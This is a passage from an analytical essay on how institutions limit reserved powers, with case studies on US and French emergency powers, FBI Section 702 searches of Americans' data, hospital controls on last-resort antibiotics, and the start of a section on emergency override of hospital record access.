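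Automatic expiry did work for the 2009 swine flu emergency. The Brennan Center found no record that anyone renewed or terminated it, so under the Act it lapsed after a year. The sunset had the modest benefit of removing a power that the president no longer wanted but might otherwise have left on the books, as happened with the four old emergencies.

Trump declared the COVID-19 national emergency in March 2020, and Biden renewed it. The Senate voted twice in 2022 to end it, but the House did not take up either resolution. Republicans won control of the House that autumn, and in early 2023 both chambers passed a resolution, which Biden signed on 10 April. He had already announced that he would end the emergency on 11 May, so Congress brought the end forward by about a month. This is still the only emergency that Congress has ended under the National Emergencies Act, and it did so with the president's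 consent.

Pressure from Congress can sometimes end the use of an emergency power before any vote. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush used an emergency declaration to suspend a rule on wages for federally funded building work. On 20 October, a congressman introduced a resolution against the declaration and could have forced a vote after 15 days. Bush revoked the declaration on the fourteenth day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that he wanted to avoid the vote.

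### The tariff case

Presidents already used IEEPA routinely when Trump became the first to impose tariffs under it, in 2025. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs, first on Canada, Mexico and China and then on almost every country. The law's long list of permitted economic measures does not include tariffs. In Koops's terms, imposing tariffs under it was a change of kind, from restricting particular foreign transactions to taxing imports in general.

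Congress tried to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs but could not. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end it and later passed a second resolution 50 to 46, but the House blocked votes on such resolutions and did not pass its own until 11 February 2026. *The House Votes to Rein In Trump’s Canada Tariffs* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) said Trump would probably veto the House resolution.

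Nine days later, on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The law lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority distinguished this from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss (*Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*).

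The Court limited what the president could do in an emergency but left the emergency declarations in force. In March 2026 Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year, although the tariffs he had declared it for were no longer lawful. Courts often refuse to judge whether an emergency is real, because they regard that as a political question. They can enforce a list of permitted actions much more easily, but not every emergency power has one. Diamond estimates that nearly 100 provisions have no meaningful condition except a presidential declaration of emergency. The ruling also came more than a year after Trump ordered the first of the tariffs, which is slow if a single use of a power can do lasting damage.

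### When renewal needs a vote

Goitein proposes that an emergency end after 30 days unless Congress approves it. A draft bill from Representative Roy's office, the *Article One Act* (2026), would require Congress to pass a law for each renewal. A president who wanted to continue an emergency would then need a majority, whereas today his opponents need two thirds of each house to end it.

In August 2025 Trump took control of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law with a 30-day limit that only Congress can extend. As the deadline approached, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control, although according to Goitein no emergency power covers the city's police. Congress did not extend the takeover, and the limit held: control lapsed in September even though Trump had openly wanted to continue.

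Frightened legislators may keep extending emergency powers, as they did in France after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, which killed 130 people. On the night of the attacks, the government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law that allowed officials to search homes and put people under house arrest without a judge's approval. Extending the emergency beyond 12 days required an act of Parliament. Parliament extended it six times, by two to seven months each time, and it lasted almost two years.

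Few French politicians wanted to end the state of emergency and then be blamed for the next attack. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week Parliament had extended the emergency by six months.

Officials also used the powers outside terrorism cases, placing about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest before the United Nations climate conference in Paris in late 2015. France's highest administrative court upheld the house arrests, reasoning that the 1955 law did not require the threat a person posed to be connected with the danger that had justified the emergency. The time limit applied to the emergency as a whole and did not restrict individual uses of the powers while it lasted.

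The state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but a law that President Macron had signed two days earlier put versions of its main measures into ordinary anti-terrorism law. Officials could still search homes and restrict suspects' movements, but under tighter conditions. A judge now had to approve each search, the powers could be used only to prevent terrorism, and suspects could not be confined to an area smaller than a municipality. Parliament set these measures to expire at the end of 2020, extended that date once, and made them permanent in July 2021.

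## FBI searches of foreign-intelligence data for Americans

The FBI's searches of foreign-intelligence data for Americans' messages spread beyond their purpose, as France's emergency powers did. But the number of searches then fell by more than 99% in four years. Several controls took effect during that time, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the fall.

### What Section 702 allows

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets American intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners outside the United States. The agencies choose the targets, and American phone and internet companies must hand over the targets' communications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general rules once a year, but not the individual targets. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to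 *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net.

The agencies may not target Americans, but when a foreign target writes to an American, the American's side of the exchange goes into the same database. An FBI agent can then search for that American's name, email address or phone number and read the results without a warrant. To wiretap the same American directly for intelligence purposes, the FBI would have to show a judge probable cause that the person was an agent of a foreign power.

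The reserved capability in this case is the FBI's warrantless search of foreign-intelligence data for information about Americans. The fullest account of its use is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG). The trigger requires an agent to be looking for foreign intelligence, to have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and to word the search so that it doesn't pull in unnecessary material. Until 2024 a search for evidence of a crime could also qualify, so the trigger left room for ordinary police work. The FBI promised to search only for these purposes, not to search rarely, so a large number of searches does not by itself prove drift.

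### How the searches spread

Justice Department lawyers regularly audit the FBI's searches. For the first several years they found no serious problems, but from about 2016 they found more and more searches that broke the rule on when agents could search. Many agents had misunderstood the rule. Some were vetting people for damaging information and had only a general reason for searching everybody, with no specific facts about each person. A batch tool let an agent search for a long list of names at once, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches.

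The improper searches continued. In 2020 and 2021 the auditors found searches for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In an April 2022 opinion, the court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Locke Step in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter.

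Congress tried to limit the use of the data in ordinary criminal inquiries by requiring the FBI, from 2018, to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI never applied for one, although the Justice Department reported several violations of the requirement. The department also told the court that the FBI had run no crime-only searches for Americans in a three-month period, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

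Many other improper searches were accidents. The FBI's systems could search several databases at once and included the Section 702 data unless the agent opted out, a default the FBI had chosen so that agents would not miss a threat. As a result, some agents searched Americans' messages without knowing it, and use of the data expanded without anyone deciding that it should.

### The controls

In June and August 2021 the FBI reversed the default in its two main search systems, so that agents had to opt in to search the Section 702 data. If an agent did not opt in, the systems could show a reminder, in case the agent had meant to include the data.

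In June 2021, the FBI also began requiring approval from one of its lawyers for any batch of 100 or more searches, and in September 2023 it extended the rule to every batch. Lawyers approved 153 batches between March and November 2022, but only 13 in the year to November 2024. The auditors had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batches run from 2019 to 2021. Since September 2023, they have found that two searches run in batches did not meet the required standard.

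From 2019, agents had to give a reason for each search for an American, but they could pick one from a drop-down menu, and the court doubted that this achieved much. From autumn 2021, they had to write the reason in their own words before they could see the results. Some agents found ways to open the results without doing so. In September 2023, the FBI closed that gap by requiring agents to give the reason before they could run the search.

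The FBI has stricter rules for searches of sensitive names. Since March 2022, its deputy director has had to approve searches for public officials, political candidates, political organisations and journalists, while a lawyer approves those for religious organisations and their leaders. Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that he refused several requests, in some cases because agents could get the information less intrusively. A colleague remembered two or three refusals. Abbate also sent some requests back to be narrowed, and some waited weeks or months. The FBI keeps no record of the requests it turns down, so outsiders cannot check how strict this approval is.

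Annual training became compulsory in 2022, and penalties followed in June 2023. After a first negligent search, an agent loses access to the data until they retrain. After a third within two years, a senior official decides whether the agent should have access at all. By November 2024 the FBI had considered more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. One of the six agents had labelled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a reason.

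In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote most of these controls into law. It also required prior approval for every search for an American, unless there was a threat to life, and banned nearly all searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Justice Department lawyers now had to audit every search the FBI labelled as being for an American, a form of *after-the-fact review* (checking uses once they have happened, with feedback or penalties).

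### The yearly counts

| Year to 30 November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figures up to 2024 are official estimates that DOJ OIG reproduces from the government's transparency reports. The last figure comes from an FBI letter to Congress that Nextgov/FCW made public in *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

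These counts leave out repeated searches for the same term. Some sources give higher figures, probably because they include repeats. For example, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives 3.4 million searches for 2021 and 204,000 for 2022. Searches fell by 94% on the higher figures and 96% on the lower ones, so the counting method does not explain the drop.

The 2021 peak is also misleading, because most of the increase came from large batches of searches in one investigation of foreign hackers who were trying to break into American infrastructure. Those searches were much closer to the law's purpose than a search for campaign donors, so 2020 is a fairer starting point. The table begins too late to show how quickly searches grew after 2008, and the evidence that they spread beyond their purpose comes from the audits.

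### Which control did the work

DOJ OIG concluded that the new default had a "major impact" on improper searches because it removed most of the accidental ones. It did not try to measure the effect of each control, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. The surveillance court compared the three months after the change in default with a three-month period earlier in 2021, and said the new default was the only apparent explanation for the fall in searches for Americans.

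That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the hacking investigation had inflated the number of searches in early 2021. But the 2022 total was also 86% below the 2020 total. The rule on large batches began in the same summer and may explain part of this, since a single batch can contain thousands of searches, though agents still ran about 50 batches a quarter in 2022. The new default is the best-supported explanation for the first fall, but there isn't enough evidence to calculate exactly how much of the fall it caused.

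This small change had a surprisingly large effect. Agents previously had to take a step to exclude the data, so they searched it even when doing so had no expected benefit. Making them take a step to include it instead raised C in the rule B > C + p × L by only a click or two, but that was enough to stop searches for which B was close to zero.

The dates suggest that the April 2024 law did not cause the second large fall, of 90% between 2023 and 2024. At the average rate for 2023, the FBI would have run about 22,000 searches between 1 December 2023 and 20 April 2024, when the law took effect. It ran only 5,518 in the whole twelve months. The rate must therefore have dropped by at least three quarters before the law required anyone to approve each search.

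This points to the changes made in 2023. The penalties began in June. In September the FBI extended its approval requirement to all batches of searches, required written reasons before each search and removed the data from one of its two main search systems. The yearly totals don't show the effect of each change separately. Staff told DOJ OIG that colleagues disliked the forms and repeated audits, and that some feared ending up in "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, so the evidence about fear is second-hand. The FBI rarely found anyone negligent, but a case could take months to decide, and the FBI could suspend the agent's access in the meantime.

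The searches that remained were also much more likely to follow the rules. The share of audited searches that did not meet the trigger fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after the 2024 law. In that last year the auditors checked 9,089 searches for Americans, including repeats, and 68 did not meet the trigger. Of these, 37 were typing errors and 13 left out a filter or other limit that should have narrowed the search. Only 18 lacked the facts to justify them. Prior approval came too late to explain most of the fall in numbers, but it may well have helped here, because a lawyer now read each reason before the search. (Hospitals have tested prior approval more directly, on reserved antibiotics.)

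The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General relied on the judgements of the department's lawyers and did not assess individual searches itself. It warned that one year was too short to show that the improvement would last. The FBI's own audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the FBI abolished the post of audit office head and moved to make the office part of another division.

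### Searches that escaped the count

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system. An agent who had opened a foreign target's communications could use it to select one person in contact with the target, possibly an American, and read only that person's exchanges. The lawyers concluded that each use of the filter was a separate search. The system had not recorded these searches, so they were not included in the yearly counts and did not go through the required approvals.

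The lawyers thought that most of these searches would have met the trigger if the original search had, because the filter only narrowed the results, but nobody could check this without records. Nobody can tell, either, whether agents substituted the filter for ordinary searches as those became harder. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and brought it back later that year, after changing the system to record each use and ask for the usual approvals.

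The problem may extend beyond the FBI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, cites 2026 media reports of an undisclosed court ruling about filter tools. The commentary says the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency had all used these tools to find Americans' messages without logging the searches. FBI director Kash Patel has said that more than 99% of the bureau's searches comply with the rules, but that figure cannot cover searches the FBI did not record.

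Labelling errors are a smaller gap in the official count, which understates searches for Americans by an unknown amount. In samples of about 11,000 searches that agents had labelled as being for foreigners, the auditors found 66 (0.6%) that were for Americans. A single agent following outdated guidance made 37 of them. Labelling errors were far more common in 2021, when the auditors found more than 60,000, so better labelling cannot explain the fall in the official count.

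### The argument over a warrant

Several FBI and Justice Department officials told DOJ OIG they were very concerned that agents might be missing important threats because of the fall in searches. The audits give this worry some support. About 9% of the searches that auditors checked in 2021 did not meet the trigger, yet the yearly number of searches has since fallen by more than 99%. If the audited searches were typical, most of the searches that disappeared would have been permissible.

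A permissible search isn't necessarily useful. Many searches return nothing, and some agents had searched the data without meaning to. Nobody at the FBI, the Justice Department or the Inspector General's office had analysed why the number of searches fell, and the review gives no example of a threat that the FBI missed because of the drop. Officials have been encouraging agents to search when they have good reason to, so the rise of about a third in 2025 could be a healthy correction. It could also be the start of new drift, and the total alone doesn't show which.

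Privacy advocates want officials to get a warrant from a judge before reading Americans' messages in the Section 702 databases. More than two dozen groups asked Congress for this requirement in a November 2026 letter, described in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They cited the searches for protesters, donors and members of Congress, and argued that constitutional protections should not depend on who is president. The lawyers who approve searches work for the FBI, and a future administration could relax the bureau's internal policies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that signed the letter, had already argued in *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) that Congress should add a warrant requirement or let the law lapse.

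The government replies that it collected the messages lawfully, so it needs no warrant to search them. Courts have not fully accepted this. According to Locke Step, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching the data is a separate event from collecting it under the Fourth Amendment. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for information about one US resident were unconstitutional, though she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

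*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that officials also defend the programme by saying that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. This is a good argument for collecting foreigners' messages, which would continue if searches for Americans required a warrant. It is little evidence of how often the useful information came from a warrantless search for an American.

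Delay is a stronger objection to requiring a warrant. An agent checking a new lead may not yet have enough evidence to satisfy a judge, and the slow approvals for sensitive names show how long careful review can take. But a warrant rule has become more practical because searches have fallen. Judges would face about 20 applications a day at the 2025 rate, down from more than 2,000 at the 2020 rate. An emergency exception could cover the most urgent cases.

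### The lapse of 2026

The 2024 law was due to expire in April 2026, and the White House wanted Congress to extend it without changes. Congress postponed the expiration while it looked for a compromise. The Banner and Backbone newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* lists the main votes. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029, with monthly outside reviews of FBI searches for Americans and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up that bill.

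The House then rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198. Locke Step attributes the result partly to a separate dispute, in which Democrats refused to support any extension unless President Trump withdrew Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans also voted no, because the bill had no warrant requirement. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026.

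Section 702 lapsed because Congress did not vote to renew it, whereas a president can renew a national emergency with a notice. Collection continued after the lapse because the surveillance court had approved the programme's rules for another year in March, and the law allows collection until that approval runs out. In November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case internet companies began refusing to cooperate.

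By early December 2026 Congress had not renewed the law. The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director had asked it to act by 9 December. Some members wanted to pass a renewal before Democrats took control of both chambers in January, by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Jim Himes, the Democrat expected to chair the House Intelligence Committee, supported a quick renewal and predicted that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". The advocacy groups opposed using the defence bill because members would have no separate vote on requiring a warrant. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027 if Congress does nothing and the court gives no new approval.

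## Last-resort antibiotics in hospitals

Hospitals provide better evidence than the FBI, which introduced its controls so close together that nobody can fully separate their effects. In hospitals, researchers have tried prior approval and after-the-fact review on comparable groups of patients and recorded the results. The reserved capability is a set of antibiotics that doctors are supposed to keep for infections other drugs can't cure. The hospital is the operator, but individual doctors choose the drugs, many times a day.

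### Why doctors hold some antibiotics back

An antibiotic kills the bacteria sensitive to it, while any resistant ones survive and multiply. Each course therefore makes the drug a little less likely to work later, often for a different patient. Resistant infections directly killed more than a million people in 2021, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026). In 2023, about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in WHO's data resisted the antibiotics that doctors use against them.

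In the rule B > C + p × L, the doctor sees the benefit B at the bedside, while most of the loss L falls on people the doctor will never meet. Unlike the loss from a shuttle explosion, this loss builds up gradually, as millions of prescriptions each do a small amount of damage.

WHO sorts antibiotics into three groups by their effect on resistance. An expert committee revises the list every two years, and the latest edition is *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025*. When WHO launched the groups in 2017, CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, described them in *WHO revises essential drug list to battle antibiotic resistance* as follows.

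| Group | Intended use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Always available, for a wide range of infections | Amoxicillin |
| Watch | First or second choice for a small number of infections | Ciprofloxacin |
| Reserve | Last resort, for the most severe cases | Colistin |

WHO uses the Access, Watch and Reserve groups to monitor prescribing and set targets, so a hospital that wants to enforce the groupings has to write its own rules. The first target was for Access drugs to make up at least 60% of each country's antibiotic use by 2023. In 2024, UN members set a global target of 70% by 2030, which would leave at most 30% for Watch and Reserve drugs together.

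WHO's *Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) report* (2025), which covers 60 countries in 2022, found that Watch drugs made up a disproportionate share of antibiotic use. Over the past two decades, use has shifted towards them, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. WHO thinks the shift partly reflects a welcome improvement in access to medicines and partly misuse, such as giving antibiotics for colds and other viral infections, which antibiotics can't treat.

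Doctors can use a last-resort drug more often without loosening their criteria for it, because as resistance spreads, more patients have infections that only the stronger drugs can cure. WHO's 2025 surveillance report, as quoted in *Antibiotic resistance surges globally, UN health agency warns* (Mishra, 2025), described resistance as "forcing clinicians to turn to last-resort antibiotics". But earlier overuse helped to create that resistance. Routine use of these drugs today therefore leads to real emergencies later, which justify still more use.

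In American hospitals, it can be hard to tell whether heavy use of a last-resort antibiotic reflects medical need or a drift into routine use. Contagion's *Carbapenem use in US hospitals diverges from current guidance* reports heavy use of carbapenems, a class of powerful antibiotics, for infections that were resistant but not severe. In 2023 the Infectious Diseases Society of America stopped recommending carbapenems as the first choice for some of these infections. Heavy use had begun before the society issued its 2020 guidance, so doctors may have been continuing an old habit after the criteria for using the drugs became stricter.

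Doctors often have to decide whether a case meets the trigger for using a last-resort antibiotic before they know which bacteria they are treating. Only 36% of countries have a national reference laboratory that can test for resistance in all the bacteria and fungi WHO monitors. Experts also disagree about what the trigger should be. GARDP (2025), a partnership that develops new antibiotics, asked WHO to redefine the Reserve group, because the current definition considers only whether a drug works against bacteria that resist several others.

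### What 221 studies found

The largest body of evidence on controls is in *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, a 2017 review by Davey and colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The review covers 221 studies of attempts to improve hospital prescribing. Of these, 58 were randomised trials and 163 had other designs, such as tracking prescriptions before and after a new rule.

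In 29 randomised trials with about 23,000 patients, the share of patients treated according to the hospital's antibiotic policy rose from 43% to 58% with controls on prescribing. In 14 trials, the average length of treatment fell by almost two days from 11 days. Across 28 trials with nearly 16,000 patients, the death rate was 11% both with and without the controls. Most of the randomised trials had weaknesses that could bias their results, but the main findings were similar when Davey and colleagues analysed only the stronger ones.

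Hospitals cut antibiotic use without any visible rise in deaths, but under the controls about four in ten patients still received treatment that broke the policy. The review also covers antibiotics in general, most of which are not last-resort drugs. Nobody has comparable evidence on whether the FBI missed threats when its agents searched less.

Davey and colleagues divided the controls into *restriction*, which uses rules to limit what doctors can prescribe, and *enablement*, which gives them advice or feedback. Each improved compliance, and restriction worked better when hospitals combined it with enablement. Advice was probably more effective when it included feedback on a doctor's own prescribing, but only 4 of 23 randomised trials of enablement used feedback. The randomised trials on compliance mostly tested enablement, so the evidence for restriction comes more from before-and-after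 studies, in which other changes at the hospital can affect the result.

The evidence that these controls slow resistance is much weaker. In 11 studies, resistant Gram-negative bacteria (one major type) fell by a median of 13%, but the middle half of the results ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 25%. Davey and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Contagion's *Effects of antibiotic restrictions on resistance in hospitalized patients* describes a later analysis, which found that restricting two classes of antibiotics reduced resistance more where it had been common beforehand. Resistant bacteria also arrive with new patients and spread between beds, so a hospital can improve its prescribing a lot and still see little change in resistance.

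### Approval before or review after

In hospitals, a specialist either approves a drug before the pharmacy releases it, or reviews the prescription afterwards and recommends keeping, changing or stopping it.

Tamma, Avdic and colleagues (2016), in *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention*, compared prior approval with review on four teams of hospital doctors. Two teams worked under prior approval and two under review for four months, then swapped for another four. At least two clinicians trained in infectious diseases judged whether each patient's treatment followed the hospital's guidelines.

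| | Prior approval | After-the-fact review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 2,686 | 2,693 |
| Share prescribed antibiotics | 29% | 27% |
| Treatment against guidelines, day 1 | 34% | 57% |
| Treatment against guidelines, day 3 | 41% | 36% |
| Median days of antibiotics per 1,000 patient-days | 8 | 6 |

Prior approval led to better treatment at first, but by the third day review led to better treatment. This is probably because approval happens when doctors know least about the infection, and nobody has to reconsider the drug afterward. Test results usually arrive over the next two or three days, and a reviewer can use them to recommend a narrower drug or none.

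The order of the two methods also mattered. Antibiotic use hardly changed in the teams that began with prior approval, then fell once they moved to review. In the teams that began with review, use fell, then stayed level after they moved to prior approval. Perhaps those doctors kept habits they had learned from the feedback, or perhaps prior approval preserved the reduction. The results fit either explanation. The study was also short, involved only four teams and did not assign patients at random.

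Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, tested prior approval and review after prescribing in smaller hospitals, with 2,692 patients. Strict prior approval proved unworkable, so the hospitals used a looser version. Reviewers recommended narrower treatment for 29% of patients, compared with 13% under the looser approval.

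Antibiotic use fell by about 4% under review compared with an earlier period, and did not fall under the looser approval. Most of this difference came from the earlier periods, when use was 965 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days for review and 927 for approval. Anderson and colleagues report that use ended up nearly the same under the two methods, at 925 for review and 931 for approval. The number of treatments that review narrowed is therefore stronger evidence for it in this trial.

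Review does not always reduce antibiotic use. At least 40% of the antibiotics associated with a hospital stay are prescribed for patients to take home, and a 2026 trial, *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, tested review of these prescriptions. The trial covered 21,842 admissions at ten hospitals, which began the reviews on staggered dates. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at discharge as often and for as long as before, although their choices improved for some patients with uncomplicated infections.

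Penalties may make review more effective. At a children's hospital in China, prior approval alone did not significantly change outpatient prescriptions. After the hospital added reviews with fines, prescriptions fell by 59%, according to *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a review of studies from poorer countries. The hospital had no comparison group. It also did not check whether the children fared worse, so the fines could have discouraged necessary prescriptions too.

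Both methods also take staff time. In the trial by Anderson and colleagues, the work typically took between 5 and 19 hours a week, depending on the hospital. Today's Hospitalist's *If it ain't broke* describes an American medical centre that began closely monitoring restricted antibiotics in 2001. Its drug costs later fluctuated as central oversight changed, and Dr Standiford, who discussed the programme with the magazine, concluded that such monitoring must be done daily.

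The comparison favours review for shortening treatment and prior approval for choosing a suitable first drug, but it does not establish that either is better overall. *Prior authorization versus prospective audit with provider feedback*, a commentary on another hospital's switch between the two, also says that researchers have not established which works best.

### Waiting for the approval desk to close

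At a teaching hospital in Philadelphia, doctors needed approval for restricted antibiotics between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. In *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (2007), LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues checked whether doctors were waiting until after 10 p.m. to order these drugs without approval, a tactic known as "stealth dosing".

Restricted drugs made up 57.0% of antibiotic orders between 10 and 11 p.m. and 49.9% during the rest of the day. If doctors ordered unrestricted drugs at their usual rate in that hour, about a quarter of the restricted orders were extra. The next day, the approval team was less likely to continue treatment ordered in that hour. This suggests that the extra orders weren't due to sicker patients in the late evening, since the team should have wanted to continue stronger drugs for patients who needed them.

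| Time of order | Surgical patients continued | Other patients continued |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 p.m., approval required | 98.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 to 11 p.m., no approval required | 60.0% | 70.8% |

The gap suggests that many of the late orders were unnecessary or against the guidelines. It does not alone prove that doctors waited, because the earlier orders had passed a check and the later ones had not. Some doctors may have chosen a restricted drug after 10 p.m. only because it was easy to get then. Either way, closing the desk lowered C, and use rose within the hour. Doctors who did wait also delayed their patients' treatment.

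Compliance can vary widely even under a single national rule. *National Antimicrobial Stewardship Performance and Antimicrobial Use* reports that 87.6% of the restricted antibiotics checked in Saudi Ministry of Health hospitals between 2021 and 2024 were dispensed according to the rules, against a target of 100%. Regional figures ranged from 42.5% to 97.7%.

### Substitution

The classic medical example of substitution comes from a 500-bed hospital in Queens, New York, that had an outbreak of *Klebsiella* bacteria resistant to cephalosporins, a large class of common antibiotics. The hospital already required approval for the newer cephalosporins, but resistance had kept rising, so in 1996 it extended the requirement to almost the whole class.

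Rahal, Urban and colleagues (1998) compared that year with the one before. The monthly quantities come from Muder's (1998) commentary on their study, in *Controlling Antibiotic Resistance*.

| | 1995 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cephalosporins, grams per month | 5,558 | 1,106 | −80% |
| Imipenem, grams per month | 197 | 474 | +141% |
| Cephalosporin-resistant *Klebsiella*, samples | 150 | 84 | −44% |
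| Imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* | | | +69% |

Doctors had moved to imipenem, a carbapenem and so one of the drugs hospitals most want to protect. It had required specialist approval throughout, so the specialists had approved more than twice as much of it as before, presumably because the usual alternatives were now restricted and more patients seemed to need it. In the decision rule, restricting the next best option raised B for imipenem.

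Rahal and colleagues still considered the policy a success. All but one of the imipenem-resistant samples of *Pseudomonas*, another kind of bacteria, responded to other antibiotics, and the hospital had fewer bacteria overall that resisted several drugs. Muder was less sure, because the study did not report infections, deaths, or changes in the use of other antibiotics. It also had no comparison hospital. He cited an editorial that likened the result to squeezing a balloon, which bulges at the other end.

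A later American case had a milder version of the problem. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Stewardship-driven Ertapenem Restriction* (2018) describes an electronic alert that helped cut use of ertapenem, another carbapenem, by 60%. Use of two other kinds of antibiotic rose about three months after the alert began. Total carbapenem use stayed stable, which suggests that doctors replaced some of the ertapenem with other carbapenems. But total antibiotic use fell, so they did not replace all of it.

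A hospital that restricts some antibiotics can tell whether doctors are switching to others only if it monitors those too. *Impact of an antimicrobial time-out program on antimicrobial consumption rate* describes Iran's national programme, which requires specialists to reassess patients on seven listed drugs but does not monitor cephalosporins and several other antibiotics that doctors could use instead. *Radical reduction of cephalosporin use at a tertiary hospital* (2011) describes a hospital that used education to cut cephalosporin prescriptions during a *Klebsiella* outbreak and made it an explicit aim from the start to prevent a rise in carbapenem use.

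### Urgent treatment and the free first dose

Doctors object that prior approval can delay treatment for patients who may die without it. *What every intensivist must know about antimicrobial stewardship* warns that restriction may be risky in intensive care, where patients need antibiotics quickly. At one hospital described in *Delayed antimicrobial administration*, doctors had to fill in written forms, or call or fax a specialist, before the pharmacy would release a restricted drug, although the hospital's guidelines allowed only 30 minutes to give a patient an urgent drug.

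The unchanged death rate in the Cochrane review only partly answers this objection, because many of the review's randomised trials tested advice rather than restriction. One randomised trial and six other studies in the review raised concerns that restriction delayed treatment or damaged trust between specialists and other doctors. Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty, so the delays may be real, but nobody knows how often they harm patients.

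Many hospitals respond by letting doctors give the first dose without approval and reviewing the prescription afterwards, much as their record systems let staff open a restricted file in an emergency and explain later. The length of time doctors can prescribe without approval varies. Contagion's *Making lemonade out of lemons* describes a hospital that let doctors start treatment during a severe shortage of one carbapenem, but required a specialist consultation if an order for either of two carbapenems lasted more than 72 hours. Iran's programme also requires a specialist to reassess the patient within 72 hours.

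One compromise is to let doctors start a restricted antibiotic provisionally but require a specialist's approval to continue it. This suits antibiotics because a reviewer can stop the treatment before the patient receives most of the doses, but it still lets some unjustified uses through. Smith, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process*, studied a large American teaching hospital that used this system. Of the provisional orders that never went to a specialist, 72% met the hospital's criteria, compared with 97% of orders that specialists started themselves.

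The free start did not remove delays either. It avoided delaying the first dose but created a new gap at the handover. When a specialist order followed a provisional one, treatment was interrupted in 24% of cases, at a point when the patient might still be seriously ill.

Allowing a first dose without approval could also encourage doctors to start restricted drugs more often. One hospital tested this when it stopped requiring approval overnight for meropenem, a carbapenem, and micafungin, an antifungal drug. Doctors did not start delaying orders until the evening, and overnight use did not jump. Orders rose gradually afterwards, but the weekly numbers varied widely and the COVID-19 pandemic cut the study short, so the rise is only weak evidence of a drift toward routine use.

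## Emergency override of access to hospital records

Many hospitals let staff open patient records that are normally closed to them if they give a reason, and the system logs the access so that somebody can check it later. Of these cases, this *override*, often called "break-glass" access, is the closest to a software lock that users can bypass in an emergency. The reserved capability is opening records outside a person's normal permissions.

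### Why hospitals need an override

Most record systems use *role-based access control*. An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as surgical ward nurse, and everyone in that role gets them. This works poorly when care doesn't follow the organisation chart, such as when patients change wards or test results arrive after they have gone home.

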